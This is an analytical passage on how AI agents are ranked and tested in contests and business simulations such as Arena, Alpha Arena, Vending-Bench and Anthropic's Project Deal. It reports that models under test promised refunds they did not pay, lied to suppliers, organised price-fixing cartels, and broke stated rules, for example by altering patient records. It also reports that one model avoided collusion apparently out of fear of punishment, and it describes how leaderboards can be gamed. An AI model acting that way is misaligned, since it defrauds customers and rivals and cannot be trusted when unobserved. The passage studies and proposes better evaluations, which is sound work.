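The organisers rejected much of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They said it contained factual errors, that all developers were welcome to submit more models, and that a developer who chose to submit fewer was not treated unfairly. They also argued that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not try. That is a reasonable objection to ranking unreleased models, but the organisers could still state how many variants each developer tested, so that readers could discount a score that was the best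 of 27.

In May 2025, the organisers announced $100 million in funding for a company to run the site, which is now called Arena. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Arena had raised $250 million by 2026 and that its annualised revenue reached $100 million that June. Arena launched its first paid product in September 2025, and Sacra infers from the rapid growth that the early customers were mainly AI developers and large businesses. Customers pay according to how much testing they do, so Arena earns more when a developer tests more variants. Arena therefore now has a financial reason not to restrict the kind of testing that Singh and colleagues criticised. This doesn't show that a customer can buy a higher rank, since visitors vote without knowing which model wrote an answer.

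### What a contest can measure well

Live contests avoid a serious weakness of fixed tests. A model asked how it would have traded in March 2020 can draw on training data that covers that month's prices, but its training data can't include next week's. Yu, Li and You (2025) make this case for live testing in *LiveTradeBench*, an academic benchmark. They ran 21 models for 50 days and found that those with high Chatbot Arena ratings did not necessarily trade better, so a win in one contest may be a poor guide to performance in another.

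Alpha Arena also left records that outsiders could check. The first season took place on the Hyperliquid exchange, which makes its trades public. For Season 1.5, Nof1 also released the prompts and the models' reasoning. The operators of the office shops have published nothing as complete.

Those records are more useful for studying behaviour than for choosing the best model. In one Season 1.5 contest, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. But Qwen had made only 43 trades in the first season, so even a marked tendency to trade often may not carry over to another market. Nof1 also found that models became inconsistent when the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably. In another trial, it barred a Gemini model from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model made a meaningless change to its plan and then went back to holding.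 A bank considering a trading agent could learn more from that episode than from the final standings.

Public contests may also miss the best traders. Alexander Izydorczyk, former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argued that people whose trading agents start working will keep quiet about them, because the profits will be worth more to them than followers.

### Rules that would make a win informative

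An organiser should run each model many times and publish every result, along with the average and the range. In trading, the runs should start on different dates, because ten copies trading in the same fortnight face the same market. Simple strategies should compete too, including a random trader, which would be easy to include. The first season of Alpha Arena did not compare the models with holding bitcoin, though Nof1 plans to add buy-and-hold and other basic strategies later.

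Giving every model the same harness helps, but a shared prompt may still suit one model better than the others. Nof1 set reasoning to the highest level for every model except Qwen3-Max, so conditions differed even with a shared prompt. An organiser could test each model in a common harness and again in one built by its developer, then report both scores. The gap between them would show how much of a win came from the software around the model.

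Developers should register their entries before the contest starts, stating the exact version and how many variants they have already tried. An unreleased model could still compete under a code name if the organiser promised to identify it afterwards, whatever the result. That rule would have let xAI keep Grok 4.20 secret during the contest while preventing it from disowning a bad result.

Tests are harder to repeat in a real shop, but Petersson has described turning the operating histories of Andon Labs' businesses into repeatable evaluations. Several models could then face the same difficult customer or late delivery hundreds of times, and the organiser could score honesty separately from profit.

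Universities can run contests without a model or a trading platform to sell. The University of Hong Kong's business school has entered models from ten families in a live currency-trading test, presented as *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* Organisers with no product still have a reason to promise a winner, because few people would follow a contest they expected to end in a tie. But with only one run per model, an honest organiser would often have to declare a tie.

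## Whether business tasks narrow the questions that get asked

Better rules would make a contest's winner more credible, but Alpha Arena and Vending-Bench would still rank agents by how much money they make. Task framing is the operator's choice of an agent's goal, setting and measure of success. Before the agent starts, this choice already limits what the experiment can find.

The operator's goal determines what counts as success, so an agent told to make a profit fails if it gives away stock, even if customers are pleased. The setting also determines who can be harmed. A simulated vending machine has no employees, so an agent running it can't message them at night the way Mona did at the Stockholm café.

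The choice of measure determines what the operator records. Customers demand refunds in Vending-Bench 2, but Epoch AI lists the final bank balance as the benchmark's only headline figure. An agent that ignores a complaint keeps the money and so scores higher, unless the simulation penalizes it in some other way. If 300 customers each asked for a $2.50 refund, an agent that refused them all would finish with $750 more than one that granted them, equal to 9% of Claude Opus 4.6's average balance.

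### What operators have asked agents to do

The table sorts 13 well-known tasks by goal. A task qualifies if an agent either used real money or dealt with people who had not designed the test, and the operator, a reporter or a research survey described the goal. The table excludes simulations, counts the machines in AI companies' offices as one task, and includes five AI Village goals that involved the public.

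| Goal | Tasks | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Run a business | Project Vend and the other office machines; the *Wall Street Journal* trial; Andon Market; the Stockholm café; the AI Village's merchandise stores | Profit or sales |
| Trade for a gain | Alpha Arena | Value of the account |
| Buy or sell for other people | Project Deal; supplies for Fortune's conference | Deals, prices and satisfaction; items bought |
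| Raise money | The AI Village's charity drive | Donations |
| Other | The AI Village's park event, acts of kindness and experiment on people; the iPhone app in CRUX | Varies |

Nine of the 13 tasks involve making, raising or spending money. The other four came from a charity and a group led by academics, so every task that a company set was commercial. If the Village is counted as one project, seven of the nine projects are commercial. The list probably exaggerates the pattern, because it includes only experiments that someone wrote about, and a shop is easy to write about.

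Tasks without a business goal can expose different failures. The AI Village's acts of kindness burdened strangers in a way that a profit figure would not have shown. But a charitable goal doesn't ensure that an operator measures the right thing, since an agent can count the thank-you notes it sends without finding out whether anyone wanted them.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and "whatever it takes"

The agent in Vending-Bench is instructed to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after a year, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that, under this instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 promised refunds it did not pay and made false claims to suppliers.

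Opus 4.6 behaved worse in Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version. Futurism reported that it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, then congratulated itself that its "pricing coordination worked". It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this months later. When rivals were desperate for stock, it sold them chocolate bars at a considerable markup. Unlike the markup, the lying is not ordinary business, and the cartel would probably be illegal in a real market.

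These runs show that Opus 4.6 would lie for money in a simulation. They don't show that the instruction made it lie, because other models had the same goal and behaved differently. GPT-5.5 paid every refund its customers requested, while Claude Opus 4.7 received hundreds of requests and paid none.

The better-behaved Claude Opus 4.8 was easy to cheat. Andon Labs found that it sent fraudulent wholesalers about 30 times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". When it turned down a chance to collude, it seemed worried about punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. These motives don't show up in a bank balance, but they matter to an owner because an agent that is honest only out of fear may cheat when it thinks nobody is checking.

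The wording still makes the results hard to interpret. "Whatever it takes" could be a figure of speech or permission to cheat. People bluff in poker without being dishonest elsewhere, and a model that recognises a simulation may treat the task as a similar game. Critics of the models reply that many people would not cheat simulated customers even if they knew that only their earnings counted, and that nobody should have to remind an assistant not to lie.

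Claude Fable 5's behavior gave some support to both sides. Andon Labs found that the model considered skipping a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It would not commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The company speculated that the model was avoiding the offences that are easiest to detect, and warned against reading too much into one evaluation.

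Andon Labs ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. These results suggest that the models differ but don't establish it, because a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten if both were equally prone to collude.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the later Claude Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, and then moved toward it anyway. A lack of legal knowledge therefore can't be the whole explanation. The model also paid customers only $8.54 across six contests.

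In Project Vend, Anthropic used the milder wording "generate profits", but the model and the customers were too different for anyone to attribute Claudius's generosity to the wording.

### Separating the model from the instruction

Researchers have varied the instruction in other settings. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in six environments. In one, two copies of a model divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each says it values them. The researchers counted a lie whenever a copy overstated its private true value by more than 10%. They ended the prompt in five ways, from a ban on manipulation to permission for it.

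Zaman and colleagues found that none of the six models lied when lying was banned. With minimal wording, Claude Opus 4.7 lied in 6% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 41%. With permission to lie, the rates were 30% and 59%. Lying rates depended heavily on the instruction, but the models also differed under the same instruction.

These results reverse the order in Vending-Bench, where GPT-5.5 was honest with suppliers and Opus 4.7 was not. The reversal fits the study's broader finding that a model's rank for manipulation in one environment barely predicted its rank in another. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. A company choosing an agent to negotiate with suppliers should therefore test it on that task rather than rely on a general reputation for honesty.

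For *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Li, Fung and colleagues wrote 40 workplace scenarios in which the agent could reach a target by breaking rules stated in its prompt, for example by altering patients' records to fill a clinical trial. Each scenario had two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only made the target attractive.

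Grok 4.20 broke the rules in 69% of runs when ordered to reach the target and in 56% when it was not. GPT-5.5 broke them in 7 of 40 runs with the order and 10 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Opus 4.7 did not break them in any of its 80 runs. Stating the rules may have prevented violations, or Opus 4.7 may be less prone to falsifying medical records than to bluffing a wholesaler. The tasks differ too much from Vending-Bench to tell which explanation is right.

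Language models may need less prompting to collude than to lie. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices against each other under two prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Prices rose further under the prompt that stressed long-run profit than under the one noting that undercutting a rival can increase sales.

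*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a similar game. It measures profit on a scale where 0 normally stands for full competition and 1 for a monopoly. Agents told simply to maximise profit averaged 0.44, and agents told explicitly to collude averaged 0.61. Removing "whatever it takes" from Vending-Bench might therefore reduce the lying without ending the price-fixing.

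Andon Labs could find out by running the same model in the same simulation with three different instructions. The first would keep the current wording, the second would ask for as much profit as possible, and the third would ask for profit within the law and without deceiving anyone. If the lies stopped under the second instruction, the phrase probably caused them. If they stopped only under the third, the model follows these limits only when they are stated. If they continued under all three, an owner could not fix the problem with a better prompt.

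Five runs of each instruction would be too few, because detecting a fall in the share of dishonest runs from 75% to 35% would take about 24 runs per instruction, or 72 in all. At the prices Andon Labs paid for solo runs, that would cost about $7,500 with GPT-6 Sol and $58,000 with GPT-6 Astra. The company could also repeat the test in a real shop, to see whether the model behaves better when there is no simulation to recognise. A person would need to be ready to pay any refund the agent withheld.

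### Who gets the worse bargain

Researchers can run an experiment in a market without asking how much an agent earns. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classifieds market among 69 employees in San Francisco, held in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents, each with $100 to spend, then haggled on Slack without consulting the employees they represented.

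Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants didn't know that the models differed. They exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus versions, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, so nobody lost real money by having the weaker agent.

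For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was $20.05, so these differences were about 13% and 12% of it. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred what Opus got them, and the other 11 preferred what Haiku got them. If they had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would have happened about a third of the time. This supports Anthropic's conclusion that people may not notice a weaker agent, though with so few people the survey could have missed a modest preference.

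The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic called the market a pilot that was not especially competitive. A market of strangers might produce larger losses or make people check their bargains more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because a finding that its best model gets better prices gives customers a reason to pay for it. But Anthropic presented the gap in prices mainly as a possible source of inequality. It also measured how people did relative to each other, which can't be learned from a single shop's profit.

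Anthropic found that asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices, after accounting for the higher prices those sellers had asked for at the start. But aggressive instructions could have made agents less honest without changing prices, and Anthropic did not report how many false statements agents made. One agent claimed to have just moved into a new home while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with a dog.

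### The same habit in the wider field

Researchers focused on performance long before agents ran shops. Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited machine-learning papers to see which values they promoted. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that an early version of the study found 87% valued performance. In the version published in 2022, only 15% of the papers explained how the work met a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential harm.

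Birhane argued in her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), that even technical values such as accuracy are not politically neutral. Profit is even less neutral, because it measures the owner's gain but not a customer's loss from an unpaid refund.

All 100 papers appeared before 2020, so startups such as Andon Labs inherited this habit. Company money may have strengthened it, but there is little evidence either way. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extended this kind of analysis to more of computer science but left whether values vary with funding to future work.

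Tests of agents on real work have a similar slant. For GDPval, a 2025 benchmark, OpenAI chose 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output, favouring mostly computer-based jobs with a high total wage bill. This is a sensible way to estimate economic value, but it gives little weight to unpaid care or small charities.

In 2025, Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford instead asked 1,500 US workers which of their tasks they wanted AI agents to take over, then matched companies backed by Y Combinator to the same tasks. About 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers had comparatively little desire to automate. The rest were with tasks workers were more willing to hand over, but investors and workers don't have the same priorities.

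### Why operators choose business

Operators have good reasons to choose commercial tasks. Money is easy to count, and a bank balance has no maximum, so a test scored in dollars stays useful after models have reached 100% on others. Companies already want agents to buy, sell and negotiate, so failures at these jobs will affect many people. Commercial tasks also give agents a reason to cheat. Andon Labs discovered the invented quotes and the cartels because cheating was profitable, and a test in which honesty always earned the most would not have revealed them.

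Andon Labs also read the agents' messages, so the narrow score did not stop it from noticing misconduct. The complaint about narrowness therefore applies more to the measure than to the goal. The company could keep its profitable task and report two more numbers with each balance, the refunds the agent owed but did not pay and the false statements it made to suppliers. Readers could then see what a developer had left out if it quoted only the balance.

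Some questions, such as how an AI manager treats its staff, would need a different experiment. Reporters have described how Luna and Mona treated theirs, but neither shop was set up to measure it. A larger café could alternate monthly between a human manager and an AI one, and count messages outside working hours, late shift changes and forgotten leave requests. Someone from outside the company should interview the staff, because people are unlikely to criticise their employer's main project to the employer.

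Profit is also a poor way to learn when an agent should refuse or stop. The Claude model that complained to the FBI about its daily fee would have been charged even after closing, so a sensible decision to close would still have cost it money. Luna's shop has cost far more than it has earned, and a good manager might have advised closing it months ago, but that advice would not satisfy an instruction to make a profit. An operator could instead give agents a mixture of sound and hopeless businesses and score the agents on whether they can tell which to close.

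Testing whether an agent should have the job at all is harder. At a minimum, Andon Labs would need a second shop with a human manager and the same $100,000, and perhaps a third where a person used ordinary stock-control software. If Luna earned more than both, an owner would have a reason to hire it, but the staff might still prefer a human boss and the neighbours a human shopkeeper. Andon Labs could ask them before the trial, and say in advance what answer would persuade it to put a person back in charge.
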